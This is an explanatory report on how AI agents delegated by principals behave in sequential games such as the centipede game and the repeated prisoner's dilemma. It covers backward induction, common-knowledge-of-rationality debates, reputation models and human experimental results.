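# Strategic behaviour of delegated AI agents in sequential games

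## What does it mean for an AI agent to play a sequential game for someone else?

In game theory, a sequential game is one in which players take turns and see earlier moves before making their own. Chess is an example, and so is much of commerce, where a customer pays before the shop ships or the shop ships before it is paid. People have long had others make such moves for them, and they now also use AI agents. Most of these agents are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. This ability lets them hold a conversation or operate software.

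The terms *principal* and *agent* come from economics. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here, a *delegated agent* is an AI system that chooses the moves in an interaction whose results fall on its principal. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that delegating involves not only splitting a task into parts but also passing authority and responsibility to whoever does the work.

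Suppose a furniture retailer and a manufacturer each have an AI agent handle an order of chairs. Neither firm trusts the other enough to send everything at once, so the agents trade in stages. The manufacturer's agent releases a small batch, the retailer's agent releases a payment that covers this batch and part of the next, the manufacturer's agent releases a larger batch, and so on. At each stage, the agent whose turn it is can *cooperate* by releasing the next instalment or *defect* by keeping what it has and breaking off. An agent that defects secures an immediate gain for its principal, the firm it represents, but both firms lose whatever the later stages would have brought.

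Parts of this already exist. Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026) reports that companies can give AI agents a budget and rules for selecting software on Amazon's cloud marketplace. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that in December 2025 the AI company ran a week-long classified market for its San Francisco staff, in which its Claude models did all the bargaining and struck 186 deals. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace for testing language-model agents, shows the stages more clearly. A buyer's agent makes an offer, the seller's agent accepts it, and the two arrange a shipment or a meeting, where the buyer may inspect the item. The sale is complete only when both sides confirm. An accepted offer does not reserve the item, and either agent can still cancel.

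A principal in such a trade can face two different kinds of problem. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call them problems of control, where an agent does not act on its principal's wishes, and problems of cooperation, where faithful agents still do badly together. In their example, two driverless cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the seafront, each loses 2. The motorway is better for a car whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it is not), so both take it and get 3 each without disobeying anyone, although they would average 4 if they split up. Sourbut and colleagues also show that the loss to the principals can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium (the only pair of strategies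 from which neither agent gains by departing alone), even when each agent shares its principal's preferences and plays without error. So when the retailer's agent breaks off after the first batch of chairs, the retailer cannot tell from the early defection alone which of the two problems it has.

### The three games

Researchers study such situations with small games whose payoffs they can state exactly. The simplest is the *trust game*. One player, the trustor, decides whether to invest a sum. If the trustor invests, the sum grows, and the other player, the trustee, either returns part of it or keeps it all. A single delivery of chairs on credit has this form.

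The *sequential prisoner's dilemma* is closely related to the trust game. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before cooperating or defecting. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) describes both games with the same four payoffs: T, the temptation to exploit a cooperator; R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating and being exploited. The order is always T > R > P > S. A full strategy in the sequential prisoner's dilemma consists of three probabilities of cooperating: as first mover, after the other player has cooperated, and after the other player has defected. The trust game needs only two probabilities, because the trustee has no move if the trustor keeps the money.

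In the *finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose simultaneously in each of a fixed number of rounds. Both know the number of rounds and see each round's results before the next, so the game is sequential across rounds but not within them. With the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, ten rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 30. If one player defects in the tenth round after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, that player gets 32 and the other gets 27. This *endgame defection* is safe because the defector knows the tenth round is the last, so the other player has no chance to retaliate.

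The *centipede game*, which goes back to a 1981 paper by the economist Robert Rosenthal, stretches the same temptation over many moves. Two players face a growing pot. The player whose turn it is can *take*, which ends the game and gives that player the larger share, or *pass*, which lets the pot grow and hands the choice to the other. To take is to defect and to pass is to cooperate. (The name comes from the diagram of the game, a long body with a short leg at every step.)

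### The running example

The running example is the same centipede game that people played in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes et al., 2026) and language models played in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels et al., 2026). The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever takes gets 75 per cent of the pot and the other player gets 25 per cent. Player A moves at the odd steps and Player B at the even ones.

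| Step | Who moves | Pot | A gets if the mover takes | B gets if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| Nobody takes, zero-end | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody takes, fair-end | – | 280 | 140 | 140 |

The game has two versions with different endings, and the players know from the start which one they are playing. In the zero-end version, everything is lost after a deadline, which Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues compare to waiting too long to harvest a crop. They compare the fair-end version to a negotiation between two parties who distrust each other but still reach an agreement.

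Consider A at step 1. Taking gives 30. If A passes and B takes at once, A gets 20, so misplaced trust costs 10 points. If B passes too, A can take 90 at step 3. A player who cares only about points should therefore pass at step 1 whenever the chance that B will pass exceeds one in seven. The same sum at step 3 demands a chance of about 45 per cent, since A now has 90 points in hand and would fall to 40. At step 5 no degree of trust is enough: A gets 150 by taking and at most 140 by passing, even in the fair-end version. B, at step 6, likewise gives up 40 points by choosing the equal split over 180. The equal split has the largest total of all the outcomes, and a player who wants only points will never bring it about. (Standard theory reasons backwards from this last step and concludes that A should take at step 1 in both versions, which leaves the two players with 40 points between them,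 although the pot could have reached 240 in the zero-end version and 280 in the fair-end version.)

A's first move thus depends on what A believes about B. The rest of this report examines whether a delegated agent defects early. It also examines whether the agent's principal, or the other party, can safely assume that the agent is rational, in the narrow sense that it always chooses what gives it the most points, or that it believes the other player is rational. Either assumption can hold without the other. An agent that cares only about its own points will still pass at step 1 if it thinks B is reasonably likely to pass, and an agent that would be happy with the equal split may take immediately because it expects B to take at step 2. An observer who sees only the first move therefore cannot tell whether an agent that takes is greedy or distrustful.

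### Four things called delegation

It also matters who chose the move. "Delegation" refers to four arrangements that differ greatly in how much they let the machine decide.

A principal may choose a ready-made agent. In the experiment reported in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), members of a group had to pay enough into a common fund to reach a target or risk a loss. Each participant's only decision was to pick, before the game began, one of five artificial agents to play in their place. Some agents paid a fixed amount every time, which for one of them was nothing, and others adjusted their payments to what they observed. The experimenters labelled the agents with letters because a name such as "reciprocal" could hint at fairness.

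A principal may instead program a rule. In the running example, the rule could be the number of times, from zero to three, that the agent passes before taking, which is how Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues describe a player's strategy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, distinguishes programming an agent from picking a ready-made one and cites work on the same kind of group task in which either method made groups more successful. Once play starts, both kinds of agent only carry out an existing rule, so anyone who can read the rule knows when the agent will take.

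This is no longer true when the principal writes instructions in plain language. NDTV reports that Claude interviewed each of 69 volunteers for Anthropic's staff market about what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate, and that Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. Instructions can be much blunter. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which each agent was told that it had "no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate" and that its only goal was its own total utility. The model still has to work out what such instructions imply for a particular move. For example, "Be fair, but don't let them cheat us" does not specify whether to pass at step 3.

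Finally, a principal may hand over the task and let the agent choose its own approach. The agent's conduct towards the other side is then its *default behaviour*, which comes from its training and from cues in the situation. This overlaps with written instructions, since companies that give a buying agent a budget and some rules still leave the choices within those limits to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues treat autonomy as one of several dimensions of delegation, running from specific, prescriptive requests to full freedom in pursuing sub-tasks. They would also set stricter limits where an action is hard to undo, such as a financial trade. A payment released for chairs that never arrive is similarly hard to undo.

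Advising a player is different from playing for them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026) gave 243 people access to the same language model in three forms during a bargaining game: an Advisor that recommended moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and a Delegate that acted by itself. Only the Delegate is a delegated agent in the sense used here, though participants could still choose to play any turn themselves.

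### How a language model is put into a game

A language model takes in and produces text, so the game has to be described in text. Saponara, Abels and colleagues first told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. They then gave it the rules, with the payoffs of every step written out as in the table above. They labelled the actions X and Y and did not use the words "take" and "pass". Finally, they gave the model its role and the history so far. At step 4, for instance, they told it that it was Player B, that Player A had chosen Y at steps 1 and 3, and that it had itself chosen Y at step 2. The model had to answer with a single letter.

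The model had no live opponent. The researchers put a separate question to it for each of the six steps, a procedure that experimental economists call the *strategy method*. Nor did they have to play the game hundreds of times to find out how often the model takes. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, so they could read off the probabilities of X and Y and rescale the two to add up to one:

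P(take at step n) = p(X) / (p(X) + p(Y))

The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. For example, the game ends at step 3 with probability (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)P₃, where P₁ is the probability of taking at step 1, and so on. A model that took with probability 0.2 at every step would end the game at step 1 in 20 per cent of cases and at step 2 in 16 per cent, and would reach the final split in about 26 per cent.

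The method takes little compute and gives a complete picture, but it has some peculiarities. The same model supplies the probabilities for both roles, so the computed endings are those of a model playing against a copy of itself. The history is also imposed: a model that would almost certainly take at step 2 still has to answer at step 4, where it is told that it passed earlier, so its later answers concern a past it would hardly ever have produced. The researchers needed the probabilities of the first piece of output, so they used only models whose step-by-step reasoning they could switch off, and the results describe models that answer immediately. In a second version of the prompt, the model was an expert predicting what a human participant would choose, so its answer there is a forecast about people.

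Other studies let agents interact directly. In the simulated market of self-interested traders, each round's prompt contained the agent's current stock, its utility so far, recent exchange rates and its possible trading partners. In *BazaarBench*, an agent receives a persona, instructions, recent history and the current listings and messages, and it acts through the platform's tools. In such set-ups, the agents' own actions create the history.

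The centipede prompt includes no principal. The prompt's payoffs "determine the earnings of both you and the other player", and the model plays as though the points were its own. The traders in the simulated market also pursue their own utility. A delegated agent plays for someone else, and a model that takes 30 points for itself at step 1 might not do the same when the points go to a furniture retailer.

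## Why does game theory predict immediate defection, and what must the players know about each other?

Game theorists solve the running example by *backward induction*, which starts at the end of the game. They work out what the last mover would choose if that player wanted only points, treat that choice as settled, and then do the same for the step before. B takes at step 6 in both versions, so at step 5 A would get 150 points by taking and 60 by letting B take. A therefore takes, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

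| Step | Who moves | Mover gets by taking | Mover gets by passing, given the choice below it in the game | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | 180 | 140 (fair-end) or 0 (zero-end) | take |
| 5 | A | 150 | 60 | take |
| 4 | B | 120 | 50 | take |
| 3 | A | 90 | 40 | take |
| 2 | B | 60 | 30 | take |
| 1 | A | 30 | 20 | take |

The two versions differ only in the amount B turns down at step 6, so the prediction for step 1 is the same in both.

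*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) gives the method as a general procedure. It applies to any finite game with *perfect information*, meaning that the players move in turn and see all earlier moves. The analyst takes a decision point where every option ends the game, finds the mover's best option, assigns its payoffs to that decision point and deletes everything beyond it. The analyst repeats this until only the opening move remains.

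The argument needs a small adjustment for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, because its players choose simultaneously within each round. In round 10, there are no later rounds to affect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect, whatever happened before. In round 9, each player can foresee this and knows that nothing they do now will change it, so the same comparison leads both to defect. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each player ends with 10 points, a third of what they would have earned by cooperating in all ten rounds.

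### Plans for steps that nobody reaches

Backward induction yields a complete *strategy* for each player, which is a choice at every one of that player's decision points, including those the strategy itself prevents the game from reaching. A's strategy is to take at step 1, and also to take at steps 3 and 5 if the game gets there. The dispute about backward induction is about the choices planned for steps that the game never reaches if the players follow their strategies.

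A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash equilibria can include empty threats. In the ultimatum game, which Apt and Simon use as an example, one player proposes how to split a good and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer of less than half, and the proposer offers exactly half. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the responder's threat is empty, because a responder who cared only about their share of the good would accept an offer of 40 per cent.

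The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard to rule out such threats. A *subgame* is what remains of the game from some decision point onwards, and a pair of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The ultimatum game, played in whole percentages, has only two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer claims everything and the responder accepts any offer. In the other, the proposer claims 99 per cent and the responder rejects only an offer of nothing. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria of a finite game of perfect information.

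In the running example, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to take at every step. The first player also takes at step 1 in every Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker standard. If the game could get past step 1 in some Nash equilibrium, the player at the last step it could reach would take. The player who moved just before would then do better by taking one step sooner, getting 30 instead of 20, 60 instead of 30, and so on up the table, so this could not be an equilibrium. Apt and Simon find the same result in a six-step centipede game with different payoffs.

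### What Aumann proved

An equilibrium is a pair of plans, each of which is a best response to the other. The usual explanation for why two players would arrive at that pair is that each is rational and knows the other is too. Aumann (1995) made this explanation precise and proved it in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*.

He represents the players' knowledge by a set of possible states of the world. Each state fixes a complete strategy for every player. A player can tell some states apart and not others, and *knows* a claim if the claim holds in every state that the player cannot tell apart from the actual one. A player is *rational* if there is no decision point at which the player knows of another strategy that would pay more from there on. A claim is *common knowledge* if all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Aumann's theorem is that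 if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a finite game of perfect information without relevant ties, they play the backward-induction strategies. (A *relevant tie* exists when a player who is about to move is indifferent between two endings that the game can still reach.)

The running example has no such ties, since A's seven possible payoffs all differ and so do B's. The proof applies to the example as follows.

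- If B is rational, B's strategy includes taking at step 6, because B knows that 180 is more than 140 or 0.
- If A knows that B is rational, A knows that passing at step 5 brings 60. A rational A therefore takes at step 5.
- If B knows that A is rational and that A knows B to be rational, B knows that A would take at step 5. A rational B therefore takes at step 4.

Each further step back adds one more layer of knowledge. For step 1, A must know that B knows that A knows that B knows that A knows that B is rational. Five layers are enough here, and a sixty-step game would need fifty-nine. Common knowledge provides however many layers a game requires.

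The condition about ties matters because a player who is indifferent between two moves may choose either, and the other player's best move can depend on which. In the ultimatum game, a responder who is offered nothing gains nothing by either accepting or rejecting, so the proposer's best claim depends on what the responder would do. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, objects to the usual remedy of changing the payoffs slightly to break the tie, because a choice that hardly matters to one player may matter a great deal to the other. He suggests that a player might break ties based on how the other has behaved. In his example, the second mover can give the first mover 1 point or 0 without changing its own payoff. If the second mover repays friendliness with friendliness, it becomes rational for the first mover to be friendly, and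 both get 1. A trading agent that is indifferent between two delivery dates is in a similar position, and the rationality of both sides does not settle which date it will choose.

### What should B believe after a pass?

Suppose that A passes at step 1 anyway, so B has to choose at step 2. B's reason for taking there was that a rational A would take at step 3. But a rational A with the knowledge the theorem assumes would not have passed at step 1, so it is not obvious why B should still expect A to act rationally at step 3.

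The economist Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987, as did another economist, Philip Reny, soon afterwards. In 1989 Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, a philosopher and an economist, made the same point about the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) lists what B might conclude. B might doubt that A is rational, that A believes B to be rational, that A believes that B believes A to be rational, or something further up the chain. Several of these doubts could lead B to expect A to pass again. With the payoffs in the running example, B should pass at step 2 if the chance that A will pass at step 3 is above one in three.

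If A's pass at step 1 would shake B's belief in A's rationality enough to make B pass too, A could take 90 at step 3, so passing at step 1 would be rational. The proof that A must take at step 1 therefore assumes that B would still believe in A's future rationality after seeing A pass. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016) calls the attitude that backward induction requires "relentlessly reborn optimism", meaning that all players, in all contingencies, go on believing in everyone's future rationality, however irrational past play has been.

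A player could instead assume that a surprising move has a sensible purpose and try to work out what it is, which game theorists call *forward induction*. This does not help A in the running example. If A is rational and passes at step 1, A must be giving up 30 points in the hope of more. A never benefits from passing at step 5, so B has no reason to pass at step 4, and A therefore has no reason to pass at step 3. The best explanation left to B is that A hopes to take 90 at step 3, so B takes 60 at step 2. Ghosh and colleagues report that in games of perfect information without relevant ties, forward induction carried to its limit gives the same outcome as backward induction, although the players' plans for unreached steps may differ. They illustrate the difference with a game by Reny. If the first player declines a safe payoff, forward induction has the second player play on where backward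 induction would have that player stop. The first player foresees this, prefers the safe payoff, and takes it.

So the objection does not show that rational players would cooperate if they interpreted a pass charitably. B's beliefs after a pass depend on whether B looks for a purpose in the move or treats it as a mistake, and Aumann's assumptions apply only to a B who has no doubt.

### Where Aumann and Stalnaker differ

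In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a discussion in which Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated that it does not. Both were right, though they appeared to be using the same definitions. Substantive rationality, Aumann's term, means that for every decision point, if the player were to reach it, the player would choose rationally there. Halpern traces the disagreement to the word "if" in this definition. To test whether B is rational at a step that the players know they will never reach, one has to imagine B there and decide what the imagined B believes.

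On Aumann's reading, B believes exactly what B believed at the start. Stalnaker instead considers the nearest state of the world in which the step is reached, where B may have changed its mind about A. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) stresses that a player who deliberates always considers situations the player knows will not arise, including what other players would believe in them.

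In a three-move game, A can stop at once with 2 points for each player. If A goes on, B can stop with 1 point each, and if B goes on as well, A can stop with 0 each or continue to an ending with 3 each. Backward induction predicts that nobody stops. But suppose B would take an unexpected move from A as a sign that A is erratic and likely to stop at the third move, leaving both with 0. B would then stop and secure 1. A, who foresees this, stops at once and gets 2. On Stalnaker's reading, both players are rational at every decision point, and this can be common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that both prefer. Aumann's reading rules this out, because B still knows at the second move that A will go on. Halpern recovers Aumann's theorem within Stalnaker's framework by adding the condition that a player who reaches a surprising step does not start to consider strategies of the other player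 that it had already ruled out.

In this example, the surprise makes a player more cautious, and doubt about the other player's rationality makes cooperation collapse. Such doubt can either increase or reduce cooperation.

For the centipede game, part of the dispute can be set aside, because immediate defection can be derived without assuming anything about rationality at unreached steps. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) assumes only that the players will choose rationally at the steps they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge when play begins. The first player still takes at once. Given what the players know, some step is the last that the game could reach. If it is later than step 1, the player who moves just before it knows that the other will take there, and would do better to take now. The game could then not reach the later step, so the last reachable step must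 be step 1. Aumann's payoffs differ from those of the running example, but the argument carries over because at every step of the example the mover prefers taking now to having the other player take next.

Aumann's and Binmore's claims are compatible, because Aumann's concerns what the players know at the start and Binmore's concerns what happens after someone deviates. Binmore argued that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation, and he has since described this claim as generally accepted. Together, the two claims imply that theory makes a firm prediction for step 1 and a much weaker one for step 2. An agent that passes at step 2 after seeing the other side pass at step 1 is therefore not necessarily irrational.

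### How much doubt is enough

Common knowledge in these theorems means absolute certainty, and Aumann warns that belief with probability 1 is not enough. A general formula gives how far from certainty a player must be before passing is the better choice. In the running example, it gives A's thresholds of one in seven at step 1 and about 45 per cent at step 3.

At step k the pot is 40k, so the mover can take 30k. If the mover passes and the opponent takes at the next step, the mover gets a quarter of the next pot, which is 10(k + 1). If the opponent passes too, the mover can take 30(k + 2) two steps later. Let p be the chance that the opponent passes. Passing with the plan of taking two steps later pays more on average than taking now if

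p × 30(k + 2) + (1 − p) × 10(k + 1) > 30k.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(20k + 50) > 20k − 10, and hence

p > (2k − 1) / (2k + 5).

| Step k | Mover | Takes now | Passes, opponent takes | Passes, opponent passes, mover takes | Chance of a pass needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 20 | 90 | 1/7, about 14% |
| 2 | B | 60 | 30 | 120 | 1/3, about 33% |
| 3 | A | 90 | 40 | 150 | 5/11, about 45% |
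| 4 | B | 120 | 50 | 180 | 7/13, about 54% |

The last row is correct because a 7/13 chance of 180 and a 6/13 chance of 50 average exactly 120. The formula ends at step 4 because a mover at step 5 or 6 has no later turn at which to take. If the mover at step 1 or 2 could do better by passing twice than by passing once, a lower chance is enough, so the table slightly overstates the trust required in those cases.

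Passing requires more confidence at each step that the other player will also pass, since the mover has more to lose and the possible gain shrinks relative to that loss. A can have reason to pass at step 1 without thinking B foolish, because B might like equal splits, misread the rules, or be thinking about A in the same way. This is one reason the prediction fits human play badly. In long centipede games, people often pass several times before one takes.

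### Why a selfish player might imitate a cooperative one

The threshold at step 1 is based on a fixed chance that B passes. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a much smaller doubt can be enough, because it can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a *conditional cooperator*, who starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Otherwise the other player is selfish in the usual way. They proved that this belief limits the number of rounds in which anyone defects, and that the limit depends on the small probability but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, the players cooperate in nearly all of it and defect only near the end.

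The ten-round game helps show why. Suppose a player's partner is a conditional cooperator with probability q and otherwise defects in every round, which is the worst case. The player could cooperate until the partner defects, defect from then on, and defect in round 10 in any case. This plan earns 32 against the conditional cooperator and 9 against the constant defector, while defecting throughout earns 14 and 10 respectively. The plan therefore gains 18 points if the partner is a conditional cooperator and loses one if not, so it has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds 1/19, or about 5 per cent. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to 1/199.

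A selfish partner who defected in round 1 would reveal that they are selfish, and both players would defect for the remaining nine rounds. By cooperating, the selfish partner can still pass for a conditional cooperator and keep collecting 3 points a round. Defecting becomes worthwhile only when few rounds remain. The other player foresees this too, so the worst case assumed above is worse than what a selfish partner would really do.

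The same thing happens on a small scale in the running example. Suppose A is known to want only points, and A thinks there is a probability q that B always passes and that otherwise B also wants only points. At step 3, A will pass only if it thinks B will pass at step 4 with probability at least 5/11. A selfish B would take at step 4, so A must believe at step 3, with probability at least 5/11, that B is the kind who always passes.

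For small q, a selfish B sometimes takes and sometimes passes at step 2 in equilibrium. If it always took, a pass would convince A that B was a constant passer. A would then pass at step 3, so a selfish B would have done better to pass and take 120. If a selfish B always passed, A would learn nothing from the pass and would take at step 3, leaving B with 30 when it could have had 60. In equilibrium, a selfish B passes just often enough that A, after seeing a pass, puts the chance that B is a constant passer at exactly 5/11. A then passes at step 3 one time in three, which makes a selfish B indifferent at step 2. The overall chance that B passes at step 2 is therefore q divided by 5/11, or 2.2q. A gains by passing at step 1 if 2.2q is above 1/7, which means q must be above 5/77, or about 6.5 per cent. Because a selfish B may imitate a constant passer, the chance of a constant passer that A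 needs in order to pass falls from one in seven to about one in fifteen. If the game had eight steps, with the pot growing as before, this threshold would fall to 3/77, just under 4 per cent.

In a game of six steps, a small doubt produces a first pass and not much more. With q at 10 per cent, A always passes at step 1, but B still takes at step 2 in 78 cases out of 100. The long cooperation that Kreps and colleagues describe appears only in long games. It also depends on what the doubt is about, because a small chance that B takes at every opportunity gives A no reason to pass.

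### What to test on AI players

The prediction that A takes at step 1 can fail for several reasons, and an AI player may depart from it where a person would not. These are the assumptions about the players that need testing, leaving aside commitments and disclosure, which let players change the game itself.

1. The payoffs are fixed, and the players know them. Megiddo has argued that a player's preferences can change during play, with the other player's welfare counting for more or for less depending on how that player has behaved. A delegated agent has the further difficulty that the payoffs are its principal's, and the principal may have described them loosely.

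2. The player maximises those payoffs. An agent that gave the other side's points the same weight as its own would pass all the way to the equal split in the fair-end version, since 280 is the largest total on offer.

3. The player reasons to the end of the game. Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, models a decision maker who foresees a fixed number of stages perfectly and lumps together whatever lies beyond them. A player who sees only as far as step 3 cannot begin the argument at step 6.

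4. The player remembers earlier moves. Backward induction itself asks little of memory, because the best choice at a step depends only on what can still follow. But a player who forgets cannot copy a partner's last move, and cannot learn from a pass that the other might be a cooperator.

5. The player is one player, and not one of many copies. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, point out that subgame perfection takes each player's strategy to be independent of the other's, and they argue that a player can rationally reject this. Suppose two copies of one model are certain to follow the same rule, and each is equally likely to be A or B. If they take at the first opportunity, each averages 20 points. If they pass once before taking, each averages 60, and if they pass twice, 100. Always passing gives 140 in the fair-end version and nothing in the zero-end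 version.

6. The player knows the horizon. Without a known last step, backward induction has nowhere to start. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in which each round is followed by another with a probability of at least one half, two players who cooperate until betrayed have no reason to defect first.

7. All of this is common knowledge. This can fail even if both players satisfy every other assumption on the list, because either of them may doubt that the other does, and at step 1 a doubt of one in seven is enough.

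## How do people play these games, and what do they expect of an AI player?

People seldom take at the first move of a centipede game. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) was the first laboratory test of the prediction that they would. The pot started at 50 cents and doubled with every pass, and the player who took got 80 per cent of it. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site at Georgia State University, the first player took at once in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher stakes. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar departures from the prediction in later experiments with other game lengths and payoffs, more than two players and other groups of people.

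A doubling pot makes passing attractive. A player who could take 80 cents out of a dollar gets 40 cents if they pass and the other player takes, and 3.20 dollars if both pass and they take two steps later. They therefore earn more on average by passing whenever the chance that the other player will pass exceeds one in seven. Because all the sums double together, this threshold is the same at every step except the last, when the other player has no move left. In the running example the threshold also starts at one in seven, but rises to 54 per cent by step 4. The second player in the 1992 game therefore had a better reason to pass than B has, and the first player could foresee that.

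The growing pot cannot be the whole explanation, however. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) reports on a version in which the two players' total never changes, so passing creates nothing to share. The equilibrium outcome is also the fair one, yet people frequently did not reach it. A little altruism could explain the passing in the 1992 game, but it gives no reason to depart from an outcome that is already fair.

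### Where people stopped in the running example

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 164 people for the zero-end version and 162 for the fair-end version through the online platform Prolific. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing two rounds in the same role, A or B, with a different partner each time. The table gives the share of games that ended at each step, estimated with a statistical model that covers both rounds and adjusts for the players' age and sex.

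| Where the game ended | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, A takes | 20% | 22% |
| Step 2, B takes | 26% | 19% |
| Step 3, A takes | 26% | 11% |
| Step 4, B takes | 16% | 10% |
| Step 5, A takes | 7% | 10% |
| Step 6, B takes | 4% | 3% |
| Nobody takes | 1% | 25% |

About one game in five ended as theory predicts. In the zero-end version, most of the others ended at step 2 or 3. In the fair-end version, a quarter of the pairs reached the equal split. The average pot at the end was about 110 points in the zero-end version and 151 in the fair-end version, compared with 40 if both players had followed backward induction.

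Players who took at step 1 because of the backward-induction argument earned less on average than they could have by passing. In the zero-end version, B took at step 2 in about 32 per cent of the games that got that far, so an A who passed once and planned to take at step 3 would have averaged about 67 points, against 30 for taking at once. In the fair-end version, the best plan against these opponents was to take at step 5, which would have brought A about 101 points. The argument in the previous section is valid, but it assumes that B will act on it too, and most of the people who played B did not.

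Nobody moves after B at step 6, so B's choice there depends only on what B wants and not on what B expects. In the fair-end version, B chose the equal split in almost nine out of ten games that reached this step, giving up 40 points so that A would get 80 more. These players had already passed twice, so they are not typical. A player does this only if they value the other's points at least half as much as their own. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model to their data in which every player gives some weight to the other's points. The best-fitting weight was 0.4 in the fair-end version and 0.1 in the zero-end version. Even 0.4 is below one half, so the model reproduces the equal splits only because its players also choose partly at random. Since both groups came from the same pool of participants, the gap between 0.4 and 0.1 probably reflects differences between the two games more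 than differences in how generous the people were.

Generosity did make some difference. Before the game, each participant made six decisions about dividing money with a stranger, which gave a score for how much they cared about others' gains. Games between two low scorers ended on average at step 2.9, and games between two high scorers at step 3.4. But in the fair-end version, many low scorers passed as well. The researchers suggest that the prospect of a fair split may have encouraged them to pass. A simpler possibility is that a selfish player who expects others to aim for the equal split should pass for a while in order to take later. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

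The participants also took a short test of whether they check an intuitive but wrong answer, and their scores were not significantly related to where the game ended. Experience did not move them towards the prediction either. In the fair-end version, the share of games that A ended at step 1 fell from 30 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the second, and 42 per cent of the players passed more often than before, while 20 per cent passed less often. In the zero-end version, the increases and decreases in passing were about equal.

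### Ability, belief and the way of asking

In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) note that people's passing is usually explained by a limited ability to reason backwards or by regard for the other player. They propose a third explanation, that people habitually overestimate how long the game will last. In their computer simulation, players who reasoned only one or two steps ahead, and erred on the optimistic side, came to dominate the population, and the strategy of taking at once never took hold. Although this result comes from a model, the people in the table similarly earned more by expecting others to pass.

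Chess players are a good test of the first explanation because they are practised at reasoning backwards. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that highly ranked chess players took at the first step in 69 per cent of games, and that grandmasters always did. In *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never took at the first step, although many of them correctly solved a counting game that requires only backward reasoning. Skill in the counting game did not predict play in the centipede game. Nobody has fully explained why the two studies disagree. But Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had students play against chess players, and those games came close to the theoretical prediction. The students' beliefs about their opponents mattered, so people's beliefs about an AI opponent should matter too.

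The way experimenters collect choices also affects when people stop. Hu and colleagues had the same people play six centipede games in three ways: choosing when their turn came, choosing in advance for every one of their turns, and naming in advance the one turn at which they would take. Naming a single turn made them stop later. Choosing in advance for every turn made no significant difference in five of the six games.

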